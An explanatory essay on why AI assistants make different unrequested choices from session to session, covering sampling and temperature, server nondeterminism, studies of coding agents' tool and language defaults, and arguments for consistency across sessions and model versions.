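# Should an AI assistant make the same unrequested choices in every session?

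## What an unrequested choice is and why it changes between sessions

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, to carry them out by writing files and running code. Suppose someone types "build me a small tool that renames my photos." The assistant can start at once, but the user has settled very little. They have not named a programming language or said whether they want a terminal command, a window with buttons or a web page. The new names could come from the date, the place or a running number. If they come from the date, the tool could use either the date the picture was taken or the date the file last changed, and the two often differ. Two pictures taken in the same second could then end up with the same name. "My photos" might mean one folder or every folder beneath it. The tool could also rename the originals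 or make renamed copies, a choice that matters if something goes wrong.

Each decision the assistant makes on these points is an unrequested choice. The user asked only for a tool, but the assistant also made a dozen decisions about it, and it may make different ones if it gets the same request in a new session tomorrow. That variation might be a flaw, a benefit, or a sign that the assistant should have asked. Judging which it is requires knowing what causes it.

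A request is *underspecified* when several materially different responses would satisfy it equally well as written. Two scripts that differ only in their variable names count as the same response, but a script that overwrites the originals is materially different from one that copies them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, for developers who write standing instructions for a model, as the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Its example is a travel adviser whose instructions cover task and tone but never mention visas. Under the broader definition, a request is underspecified even if the user doesn't care about the missing detail, such as which language the photo tool is in.

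An assistant's *default* is the option it takes on a point left open. In ordinary software, a programmer fixes the default in advance. An assistant may tend to choose Python even if nobody specified that preference, and it might not choose Python every time. *Independent sessions* are conversations or runs that share no memory. This condition matters because some assistants keep notes. If a note from Monday records that the user got a Python script, choosing Python on Tuesday is no evidence of a stable default.

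### From scores to a choice

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one after another. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, follow a single step with invented numbers. A customer-support agent can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question or deny the request, and the model gives these four options scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The conversion to probabilities is

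p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of option i and T is a setting called the *temperature*. At T = 1 the four probabilities come out at 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The software then samples. In effect it cuts a line of length one into four pieces of those lengths, draws a pseudo-random number between zero and one, and takes the option on whose piece the number lands. So the agent looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and does something else in the rest.

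Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely action. At T = 0.5 the probability of looking up the order rises to 86.9%, and at T = 2 it falls to 45.3%. The probability of asking a clarifying question drops from 14% at T = 1 to 4% at T = 0.5. In this toy case, whether the agent consults the user depends on sampling, and lowering the temperature to make the agent more repeatable also makes it ask less often.

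Each token the software picks is added to the text the model uses to score the next one, so early tokens constrain later ones. An answer that opens with "Here is a Python script" will almost certainly continue in Python. Many current models also write out their reasoning before the answer, and a passing remark there, such as that the user probably has a Mac, can determine the programming language before any code appears.

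In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such points of commitment in GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. At each token in an answer, they substituted other tokens the model might plausibly have produced, had the model finish the text many times, and counted the final answers. On one question, the correct answer was the most common result until the 34th token, when a wrong answer abruptly replaced it. Some forks were at punctuation marks, so the token that decides the language of the photo tool may have no obvious connection to languages.

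Such forks are hard to spot from the probabilities alone. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that only a minority of tokens in written-out reasoning are highly uncertain, and treats these as the forks. But *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that many uncertain tokens are choices between near-synonyms, such as "company" and "company's", that don't affect what follows. Its solution, similar to that of Bigelow and colleagues, is to substitute the token, rerun the model and check whether anything later in the text changes.

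When an assistant acts as well as writes, its earlier actions shape what it does next, just as its earlier text does. Hydari and Iqbal describe a second loop around the first, in which the system interprets the model's output as an action, carries it out, and feeds the result back to the model. Once the assistant has created a file called rename.py, the folder contains a Python file at every later step.

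### A worked example

Suppose that over many repetitions of the photo request an assistant uses Python 70% of the time, TypeScript 20% and Go 10%. These figures are its *choice distribution* on the question of language. The chance that two independent sessions make the same choice, their *pairwise agreement*, is the chance that both use Python, plus the chance that both use TypeScript, plus the chance that both use Go:

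0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

An assistant with a strong favourite therefore picks different programming languages in nearly half of all pairs of sessions. Language is only one of the choices left open. If five such choices had the same distribution and were independent, two sessions would match on all five less than 5% of the time. The true figure would be higher because the choices influence one another. For example, a tool written in Go is more likely to be a terminal command than a web page.

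If the choice of language depended on a single token, the effect of temperature would be easy to calculate. Halving T squares each probability, which again gives 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum makes them add up to one and gives about 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019. Pairwise agreement then rises from 0.54 to about 0.83.

Real choices are spread over many tokens, so lowering the temperature can reduce agreement between sessions. Suppose an answer can open in nine ways, and the opening determines the language. Seven openings lead to Python, each with probability 0.10. One leads to TypeScript, with probability 0.20, and one to Go, with probability 0.10. The choice distribution is still 70/20/10. Halving the temperature lowers Python to 58%, raises TypeScript to 33%, and reduces agreement to 0.46. At temperature zero, the assistant writes TypeScript every time, because the TypeScript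 opening is the most likely first token. These numbers are contrived, but the effect is general. A low temperature raises the probability of the most likely next token, which may not lead to the most likely choice.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token at each step. Even without the random draw, the same request often produces different text on ordinary servers.

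Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations to limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the variation in a model's answers to the way servers process many users' requests together in a *batch*. The server groups its additions differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding in one user's answer depends on how busy the service is. A common explanation was that graphics processors work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but the article found this incomplete because the server's calculations come out the same each time it receives exactly the same set of requests. When two tokens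 have nearly equal scores, a difference in rounding can reverse their order, and the two versions of the answer then differ from that token on.

To show the size of the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were identical in every text. From the 103rd, 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company replaced the routines with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

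Another cause of variation, besides batching, is storing the computation for the opening of a prompt and reusing it when another prompt opens the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this with every request sent alone, so that other requests could not affect the result. Reuse still changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which changes the arithmetic.

Making output repeatable has slowed generation, though the slowdown is shrinking. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) described deterministic operation as largely confined to debugging and verification, and attributed this to slow batch-invariant routines. By November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had presented a faster method. The deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while the new method took between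 1.04 and 1.17 times as long. *Detent* also reported that, under the standard settings, changing only the load on the server changed one program's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

Many developers cannot set the temperature to zero. A request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to the 7 October entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message from an older model that rejected a temperature of 0.2 because it supported only the default value of 1. Some services let a developer fix the *seed*, the starting point of the pseudo-random draws, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes repeatable output as a best effort, not a guarantee.

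A model's choice can stay the same across runs even when its wording changes. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on multiple-choice questions at temperature zero, and counted identical texts and identical answers separately. One task was to pick the funniest alteration of a band or film title. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o did not produce the same text in all ten runs for any of the 250 questions, but it picked the same option in all ten for 95.2% of them. On college mathematics, it picked the same option in all ten runs for only half the questions. Rounding would probably change a default mainly where two options are nearly tied.

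Even if an engineer removed all of these effects and the assistant returned the same photo tool, character for character, every time, the request would be just as underspecified. The user still would not have said which language they want or whether to keep the originals. With a fixed seed and the 70/20/10 distribution, about one seed in ten would produce Go in every session. The output is also guaranteed to stay the same only if the exact wording of the request does. A user who types "pictures" instead of "photos" may get a different tool.

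### Three kinds of stability

*Run-to-run stability* is how often a model makes the same choice when given the identical request again in the same setting. Sampling, batching and caching all affect it. *Rewording stability* is how often the choice stays the same when the request is rephrased without changing its meaning. *Version stability* is how far a default stays the same from one version of a model to the next.

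People often confuse variation between identical runs, sensitivity to wording, and change between model versions, but each can occur without the others. An assistant that always gives the same response to the same prompt may still switch from Python to Go when "photos" becomes "pictures". A model that always chose Python may be replaced by one that always chooses TypeScript, and every user notices the change even though each model is consistent from run to run. If the 70/20/10 distribution stayed the same through every rewording and every new version, two sessions would still disagree 46% of the time.

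Yang and colleagues tested the effects of both changing the prompt and changing the model version, using models from 2024 and early 2025. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks, wrote prompts that each stated ten of them, and checked how often the models met the requirements that a prompt left out. The success rate on an unstated requirement varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the figure for stated ones. The prompts differed in content as well as phrasing, so this is a harsher test than rewording alone. They also compared successive releases of the same models. The August 2024 release of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May release to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Drops of more than 20% between releases were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One would expect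 this if later training improves how well a model follows instructions but also changes what it does without them.

None of the three covers a choice that changes because the project or the user has changed. If the photo folder already contains a TypeScript program, or the user has said that they cannot install Python, an assistant that switches to TypeScript is adapting, and counting the switch as instability would penalise it for reading the situation correctly. Telling adaptation from instability takes some care, because an assistant's input includes much that the user never typed. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, stored memory, the available tools and the time of day among the things that can differ between two apparently identical runs. Only some of these differences justify a different choice. An assistant that switches from Python to Go because the clock time is later, for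 example, is not adapting to the project or the user.

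## How much assistants' unrequested choices vary in practice

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (February 2026), Ong and Vikati tested all three kinds of stability on one set of open-ended requests. They sent the requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and installs software as well as giving advice. Typical requests were "i need a database, what should i use" and "add user authentication", and none named a tool.

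The researchers wrote 100 prompts, five phrasings for each of 20 categories of tool. They ran them in four starter projects: a web application built with Next.js, a data service in Python, a React application that runs entirely in the browser, and a command-line program. They skipped categories that didn't fit a project, such as payments in a command-line program, which left 270 combinations of prompt and project. They ran each combination three times on each of three Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and reset the project after every prompt so that earlier runs could not affect later ones. This produced 2,430 successful responses.

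All three runs picked the same tool in 73% of cases, only two agreed in 25%, and all three differed in 2.5%. On average, any two runs agreed about 81% of the time, so someone who asks Claude Code the same question twice in the same project gets a different tool roughly one time in five.

Agreement varied widely between categories. For CI/CD, the automatic testing and publishing of code after each change, all three runs agreed 93% of the time, and GitHub Actions received 152 of the 162 picks. For real-time features, such as live chat, all three agreed only 40% of the time, and Opus 4.6 alone picked 14 different tools. Ong and Vikati attribute the difference to whether a category has a clear market leader. The requests may also differ in how much they leave open. Some real-time tools only push updates from the server to the browser, while others carry messages both ways, so two runs that picked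 different tools may have been choosing them for different features.

In 136 responses, or 5.6% of the total, Claude Code made no choice and instead asked a clarifying question, such as how many background jobs the user expected to run. This was most common for background jobs and for feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on for some users and off for others. Both were among the four categories with the least agreement between runs.

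### When runs agree but wordings don't

To measure rewording stability, Ong and Vikati found the most common pick for each of the five phrasings and counted how many phrasings shared the same one. The average was 76%. A category's score on this measure could be very different from its score on repeated runs:

| Category | All three runs agree | Phrasings with the same top tool |
|---|---|---|
| CI/CD | 93% | 5 of 5 |
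| Package manager | 93% | 3 of 5 |
| Payments | 87% | 5 of 5 |
| Authentication | 60% | 5 of 5 |
| File storage | 60% | 2 of 5 or fewer |
| Feature flags | 53% | 4 of 5 |
| Real-time features | 40% | 2 of 5 or fewer |

Claude Code's choice of package manager, the tool that downloads the libraries a project depends on, was as repeatable as its choice of CI/CD tool when the wording stayed the same. In the Next.js project, each of the three models picked pnpm 60% of the time. This is what would happen if three phrasings always led to pnpm and two always led to something else.

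Authentication, the code that lets users log in, shows the reverse. The same option was the most common under all five phrasings, yet the three runs often disagreed. Both can be true because an option can be the most common without being chosen every time. If an assistant chose among three options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time under every phrasing, the most common option would always be the same, but three runs would all match only about 35% of the time. Most of the disagreement probably came from the React project, where Claude Code's most common choice accounted for only 44% of picks. By comparison, it wrote its own login code in every Python pick and used a library called NextAuth.js in 91% of the Next.js picks.

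The 76% average probably understates how stable choices are under rewording, because some of the phrasings ask for different things. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a July 2026 follow-up to the firm's February study, reports that the newer model Claude Fable 5 picked PostHog in all nine runs when asked which feature-flag service to use. Across all the feature-flag prompts, which include the instruction "add feature flags", it wrote its own code in 71% of its picks. A user who asks for a service has ruled out custom code, so the model was right to answer the two requests differently.

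### What changes when a new model arrives

The largest shift in the February study was between models. In the Next.js project, the prompts about database tools asked for a library that lets a program read and write a database without hand-written queries. Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma in 11 of 14 cases (79%), and Opus 4.5 picked it in 6 of 15 (40%). Opus 4.6 picked a newer library, Drizzle, in all 15 of its cases. Sonnet and Opus are separate product lines, so the two Opus models, which are one release apart, are the better test of whether choices stay the same between versions.

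Ong and Vikati noticed that newer models tended to choose newer tools and suggested that more recent training data was the reason. The July report makes that explanation less plausible, because it lists August 2025 as the end of the training data for all three models. Differences in the mix of data or in later training could still explain the change.

The February report also says that the three models shared a top tool in 18 of 20 categories. They agreed less often when each category was counted separately in each project, in 38 of 54 comparisons (70%).

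For the July report, Amplifying ran the same prompts on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. In six of the 19 categories it compared, the most common answer had changed since February. The newer models also wrote the code themselves, instead of installing a tool, more often than the earlier ones. Homemade code made up 11% of Sonnet 4.5's picks and 21.4% of Fable 5's. For caching, which means storing recent results for reuse, the share rose from zero to 57%. A developer who expected the caching product Redis would more often have received a short homemade cache from Fable 5, with a note naming Redis as the later replacement.

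Not every change lasted. Fable 5 picked Drizzle 13 times and Prisma once, but Opus 4.8 went back to Prisma on some prompts. On the 248 prompts that both models answered, they agreed 95% of the time on whether to write the code or use an existing tool, and 80% of the time on the exact tool. The 80% is close to the 81% agreement between two runs of a single model in February, but the figures aren't strictly comparable. Amplifying compared the two models using each one's most common pick over several runs, which evens out some of the run-to-run variation.

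### Weaknesses of the February figures

Three runs are too few to show how much any single choice varies. A model that picks an option 70% of the time will pick it in all three runs about a third of the time, so three runs can match even when the choice varies a good deal. The category averages are more reliable because they pool many sets of three runs.

The starter projects also influenced the answers. Claude Code recommended FastAPI, a Python web framework, every time in a project that already used it, which shows that the model read the files. The overall agreement figure might well be lower in an empty folder.

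A third weakness is that a Claude model read each response and recorded the pick. The researchers checked 50 of these records by hand and found about 85% accurate. If the errors were random, even a perfectly consistent assistant would appear to agree with itself in only about 61% of sets of three (0.85³). The measured figure was 73%, so either the same errors tended to recur or the true accuracy was higher, but recording errors may still account for some of the apparent variation. The labels could also hide variation, because all homemade code counted as one option, so two runs that produced quite different login systems would count as agreeing.

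Finally, the publisher has a commercial interest in the subject. Amplifying (2026) describes its business as helping developer-tool teams measure and improve how coding agents find and use their products. It benefits if readers believe agents' choices matter and that a vendor can change them. But it published the prompts, raw responses and analysis code, so others can check the counts.

### Python by default

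In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) avoid several of these problems. They gave the models no existing project and no standing instructions, repeated some requests 100 times, and used a simple program to identify the programming language from the label that models attach to a block of code. The study's drawback is that its eight models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all date from 2024 or earlier.

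The researchers first took short programming problems from six public collections, removed any that named a language, and collected three answers to each. Depending on the model, Python appeared in the answers to 90% to 97% of the problems. The exception was a collection based on comments in Java programs, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java for 54% of the problems and Python for 39%. None of those problems mentioned Java, so something in their style or content must have led the model to use it.

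They then asked eight models for the initial code of five larger projects for which they considered Python a poor fit, including a trading platform that has to react with very little delay. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). The models never used Rust, a language designed for this kind of work.

In many combinations of model and task, the model made the same choice in all 100 runs. When asked for a high-performance web server, Claude 3.5 Haiku always wrote Python, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always wrote JavaScript, and Llama 3.2 always wrote Go. Other choices were evenly split. For a command-line program that works closely with the operating system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used C in half its answers and Python in the other half.

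Twist and colleagues ranked languages and libraries by how often each model used them, then calculated the correlation between each pair of models' rankings, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). On the short problems, the median correlation was 0.54 for languages and 0.53 for libraries. They assume this similarity comes from shared training data, such as public code on GitHub. On the larger projects, only 16% of the correlations were statistically significant. Models therefore look more alike on textbook exercises than on open-ended requests, where unrequested choices have the most effect.

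The wording of the prompt had little effect on which libraries the models favored, but a very large effect on one model's choice of language. The researchers tested four versions of the library instruction on two of the models, ranging from a demand for at least one external library to a request to avoid them unless strictly necessary. The request to avoid them reduced how often the models used external libraries, but the same few libraries remained the most used throughout. In the language test, the researchers added a sentence asking the model to think step by step about which language to use and why. The sentence added no information about what the user needed. Without it, GPT-4o-mini had written the trading platform in Python in all 100 runs. With it, the model used C++ in 88% of its answers and Python in 9%.

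When asked separately to rank languages for these projects, the models put their most-used language first in only 7 of the 40 combinations, so these picks may not reflect preferences.

Lowering the temperature reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini wrote the web server in JavaScript in 73% of its answers and in Python in 27%. At 1.5, the highest setting the researchers tried, the figures were 58% and 39%. The split at temperature zero may come from rounding differences that change an early token.

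### Small coding choices and whole applications

A more recent experiment with newer agents found that their defaults hardly varied. *Precedent or Intent?* (October 2026) examined six choices between two ways of writing the same piece of a Python web program. Four coding agents from two providers made each choice a total of 60 times. One choice was how to select the right function for a request, either by looking it up in a table or by checking a list of conditions one by one. With no earlier code to follow, the agents used the table in 59 of 60 runs. All four agents had the same default on each of the six choices.

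The agents then received a program whose six existing parts all used the opposite method. They followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs, and none of the 60 runs used the lookup table. Because the agents were adapting to the project, this change does not count as instability.

These near-perfect figures are compatible with the 40% agreement on real-time features. According to *Precedent or Intent?*, each of the six defaults was the most direct way to write the required behaviour in Python. No real-time tool is as obvious a choice, so one would expect the picks to vary more.

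Larger jobs involve many such choices, and their results vary more. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) compared seven runs of Opus 4.6 with identical settings, looking at how many functions worked, how many files the model created and how much styling code it wrote. The finished software differed between runs, but it varied less when the model was set to a higher reasoning effort.

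*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) has many more repetitions, with 52 runs for each of six agent-model pairings. But it recorded the resulting programs' scores, and two programs with the same score can have entirely different designs.

### When the user writes in another language

A translated request is an extreme case of rewording, and it may also tell the assistant something about the user. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, put 60 questions about developer tools to three agents in English and in Chinese. The agents ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. No question named a product or mentioned China, and all the traffic came from US internet addresses. Each agent answered everything twice, which gives a baseline for how often the first choice changes without any translation:

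| Model | Top pick changed when asked again | Top pick changed when translated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21% | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | 30% | 47% |
| GLM-5.2 | 35% | 61% |

Translation made a difference for all three assistants, but about two-thirds of the changes in Claude's answers, and a little over half of those in GLM-5.2's, would be expected from asking the same question again.

Much of the remaining change was toward companies that mainly serve mainland China, which received less than 2% of each model's picks in English and between 20% and 31% in Chinese. The models often gave practical reasons, for example that Google's notification service doesn't reach Android phones in China. A different recommendation is good advice if the user's customers are there. But the language of a question is only weak evidence of where the product will be used, so a Chinese-speaking developer in California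 with American customers would get the same recommendation for no good reason.

The assistants often dealt with this by giving separate recommendations for the domestic and overseas markets. Claude did so in 28% of its Chinese answers, and the other two models did so in nearly 60%. Some choices were the same in both languages. On two database questions, all three agents recommended TiDB in all 48 responses. Asked which company's language model to build on, Claude Code named Anthropic in all 60 answers. Ong and Vikati tested complete products, so instructions that Anthropic wrote into Claude Code could explain that choice.

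Political questions offer a cleaner test, since translating a ballot question gives a model no practical reason to change its answer. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested eight models on yes-or-no ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions and Claude on 93.8%, but a Mistral model did so on only 50%. The Mistral model answered yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, though it also refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

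Users rarely specify what language the assistant should reply in, so the assistant has to choose. Someone who writes in German presumably wants an answer in German. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes worked out the right answer in English but didn't translate it, replying "green" when the correct answer to a German question was "grün". *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) calls a reply in a language other than the requested one *language confusion*, and treats it as a more basic failure than a wrong answer because the user may not understand the reply.

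An explicit instruction does not always prevent variation. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two small reasoning models were told to answer in a stated language but could reason in any language. On the hardest problems, one model answered in the stated language less than 90% of the time for six of the eight languages, and the other did so for seven.

Removing the random draw, so that a model always picks the highest-scoring token, would not stop it from switching languages. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points at which a token from the wrong language was among the candidates in one small Qwen3 model. The wrong-language token had the highest score 57% of the time. The models with the worst results in these tests are small ones that anyone can download, and the rates may be quite different for the large assistants that most people use.

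### Claude Code against Codex

Two people who use different assistants may see more variation than either sees alone. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (March 2026) compared Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 60 prompts in five projects. The two agents' most common pick was the same in 7 of 12 categories. In six of those seven, the shared pick was homemade code, a label that can cover very different programs.

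Some of the widest gaps involved products that Anthropic or OpenAI owns. When choosing software to run JavaScript programs, Claude Code picked Bun 63% of the time and Codex picked it 13% of the time. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025. For feature flags, Codex picked OpenAI's Statsig 27% of the time and Claude Code never picked it. Amplifying points out that differences in training data or documentation could also produce these gaps.

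Most of these choices affect convenience or cost. Ong and Vikati (2026) studied choices that affect security in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*. They had both agents build the same web application in six steps, with instructions that asked for features such as logins and file uploads but left most of the security methods open. Each agent built the application three times in Python with FastAPI and three times in Next.js, for 12 sessions in all.

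Applications should store passwords in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse, and each assistant's method for doing this did not vary within a setting. Claude Code used bcrypt in all six of its sessions. Codex used PBKDF2 in every Python session and scrypt in every Next.js session. All three methods are sound, so the difference would matter mainly to a team that had standardised on one of them.

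The agents were less consistent in how they handled the signed token that proves a user has logged in. Claude Code always used an existing library, though not always the same one. Codex used a library in two of its three Python sessions and wrote the code itself in the third. That code did not check the signing method named in a token, and it compared signatures in a way that could, in theory, leak information through timing. The instructions were identical in all three sessions, so a user could not have predicted which version they would get.

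The framework also affected how consistent the results were. On tests of the features the instructions did ask for, each agent got the same score in all three Python (FastAPI) sessions. In Next.js, Claude Code's scores ranged from 60% to 92% and Codex's from 56% to 88%. FastAPI has ready-made parts for several of these features, while in Next.js the agents had to write more of the code themselves.

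The most consistent result was that, in all 12 sessions, the two agents did not limit how quickly someone could guess passwords. None of the applications sent the three standard security headers the researchers looked for, and only three of the 12 refused the single letter "a" as a password. A user who repeated the request to check the missing limit on password guesses would have found it missing again.

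## The case for making the same choice every time

Suppose the photo tool from the opening example puts its renamed copies in a new folder, and the user sets up a nightly backup of that folder. A month later they ask for the same tool on a second computer, and this time the assistant renames the originals where they are. Either tool would have been acceptable the first time, but the second one creates no new folder, so the backup saves nothing until the user notices and fixes it. People plan around what a tool does, so an unexplained change makes work for them even when the new result is as good as the old one.

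In *New Paper*, an article introducing their research on AI agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare a reliable agent to a reliable colleague, who doesn't get something right today and wrong tomorrow. The agents they tested had consistency scores of only 30% to 75%. One remedy they suggest is an agent that tries different strategies during development, then follows a single plan once people are using it. But they say a creative writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be terrible at its job, and they accept more variation wherever a person reviews the output.

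The case for consistency allows the assistant to adapt to the project or the user. Supporters can argue that consistency lets users form an accurate picture of the assistant, makes parts from separate sessions fit together, lets developers test and audit behaviour, and gives people who make the same request the same treatment.

### Learning what to expect

If the photo tool always makes copies, the user soon learns this and can keep requests short, mentioning the originals only when they want something else. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that developers may not care which of two behaviours a model shows, but still expect it to be consistent so that people using their product can learn what to expect from it.

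A default that usually holds can mislead people more than one that obviously varies. If the assistant makes copies 90% of the time, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that a user's first five requests will all produce copies. That user would reasonably conclude that it always makes copies, and one request in ten would then surprise them. If the split were even, they would probably notice by the third request and start saying what they wanted.

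User studies show that people notice inconsistency and draw conclusions from it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. One participant trusted it less because it answered simple questions inconsistently. The researchers then gave 308 people prepared answers from a fictional model. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, so the inconsistency helped them by exposing mistakes.

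In a smaller study, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people at a university either one answer from GPT-4 or ten answers to the same question, and told them to imagine having asked on ten occasions. One participant said the model seemed reliable because the ten answers were similar. Another said frequent disagreement would lower their trust, but also took the variety as a sign that the model knew a lot. Trust questionnaires showed no statistically significant differences between one answer and ten.

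Unlike most of the questions in these studies, the choice between Python and Go usually has no right answer. Still, the comments suggest that very stable defaults carry a risk. Someone who sees an assistant pick the same database every time can predict its next choice, but may also conclude, with much less justification, that it has good reasons for that choice.

### When a familiar model disappears

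The best-documented reactions to a changed assistant come from ChatGPT users. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o for most of them. Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the protest. About 13% described dependence on the model for work. These users had learned its quirks, developed ways of prompting it and built processes around its output, and its removal made that effort worthless. One, who used GPT-4o in a creative business, called its loss without notice "a huge blow to business". The argument for stability predicts losses like these. But about 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, which has little to do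 with defaults.

Some of the anger was about having no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%). A company could address that complaint by letting people keep the old version, without making any model more consistent.

OpenAI (2026) later said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move "key use cases", such as generating creative ideas, and preferred its style and warmth. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. By then only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day.

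In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the protest for longer and used a small OpenAI model to sort 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% said nothing else could adequately replace it. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared working history, the reason closest to the backup example. A post could count under two of these reasons.

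Users have made similar complaints about a more recent retirement. *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (Qué!, 2026) reports that OpenAI will withdraw GPT-5.6 on 23 December 2026 and has made GPT-6.2 Sol the default in ChatGPT. It also describes users protesting on X about losing their favourite model. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of the old model consider the new one inferior.

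That last complaint weakens the protests as evidence for stability. The argument for stability is that a change creates work for people even when both versions are acceptable, and many of these users found the replacement unacceptable. The posts also come from a small and vocal group. The 1,482 posts that Lai studied came from 381 accounts, and Wu's much larger collection came from 6,270 accounts.

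Like other chat models, GPT-4o drew its words at random, so its answers differed from one session to the next. Its users still described it as dependable. They seem to have learned its tendencies without needing identical answers, so the protests support version stability much more than run-to-run stability.

OpenAI accepts in its policies that replacing a model makes work for customers. Its *Deprecations* page explains that notice periods give developers time to evaluate a replacement, test their applications with it and migrate. *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes how organisations whose workflows rely on an older model can keep it for a limited time.

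Notice doesn't help with changes that users can't see. Wu recounts that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. A user who saw the style of the answers change couldn't easily tell whether the cause was chance, a new version or a switch of model.

### Ten sessions on one project

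Large jobs rarely fit into a single session. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 37% of developers said they often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, and 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

Suppose that a company uses ten separate sessions to write ten parts of a booking system, and that nobody has said how to store times. The assistant usually stores them in universal time, with probability 0.9, and otherwise uses the local time of the server. If the sessions are independent, the chance that all ten take the usual default is

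0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

In about 39% of such projects, exactly one part would use local time, and in another 26%, two or more would. A single mismatched part is enough to show a customer's appointment at the wrong hour. Each session looks dependable on its own, but for all ten to agree in 95% of projects, each would have to take the default about 99.5% of the time. If the request left five such choices open, each independent and with its own 90% default, all ten parts would agree on all five in about one project in 200.

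The figure of 0.9 is realistic. With a default of that probability, three runs would all agree about 73% of the time, and two runs about 82% of the time. Ong and Vikati found averages of 73% and 81% for Claude Code in February 2026. Those averages combine choices that hardly varied with choices that varied a great deal, so there may be no single default with a probability of 0.9.

The calculation assumes that no session can see what the others wrote, which is often false in a shared project. In the experiment with web programs described earlier, coding agents almost always followed the existing code instead of their own defaults. If the first session stores times in universal time and the other nine read its code, all ten parts will probably match, even if each session would otherwise have chosen at random. Existing code is also a better guide than a universal default because it reflects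 what this company does.

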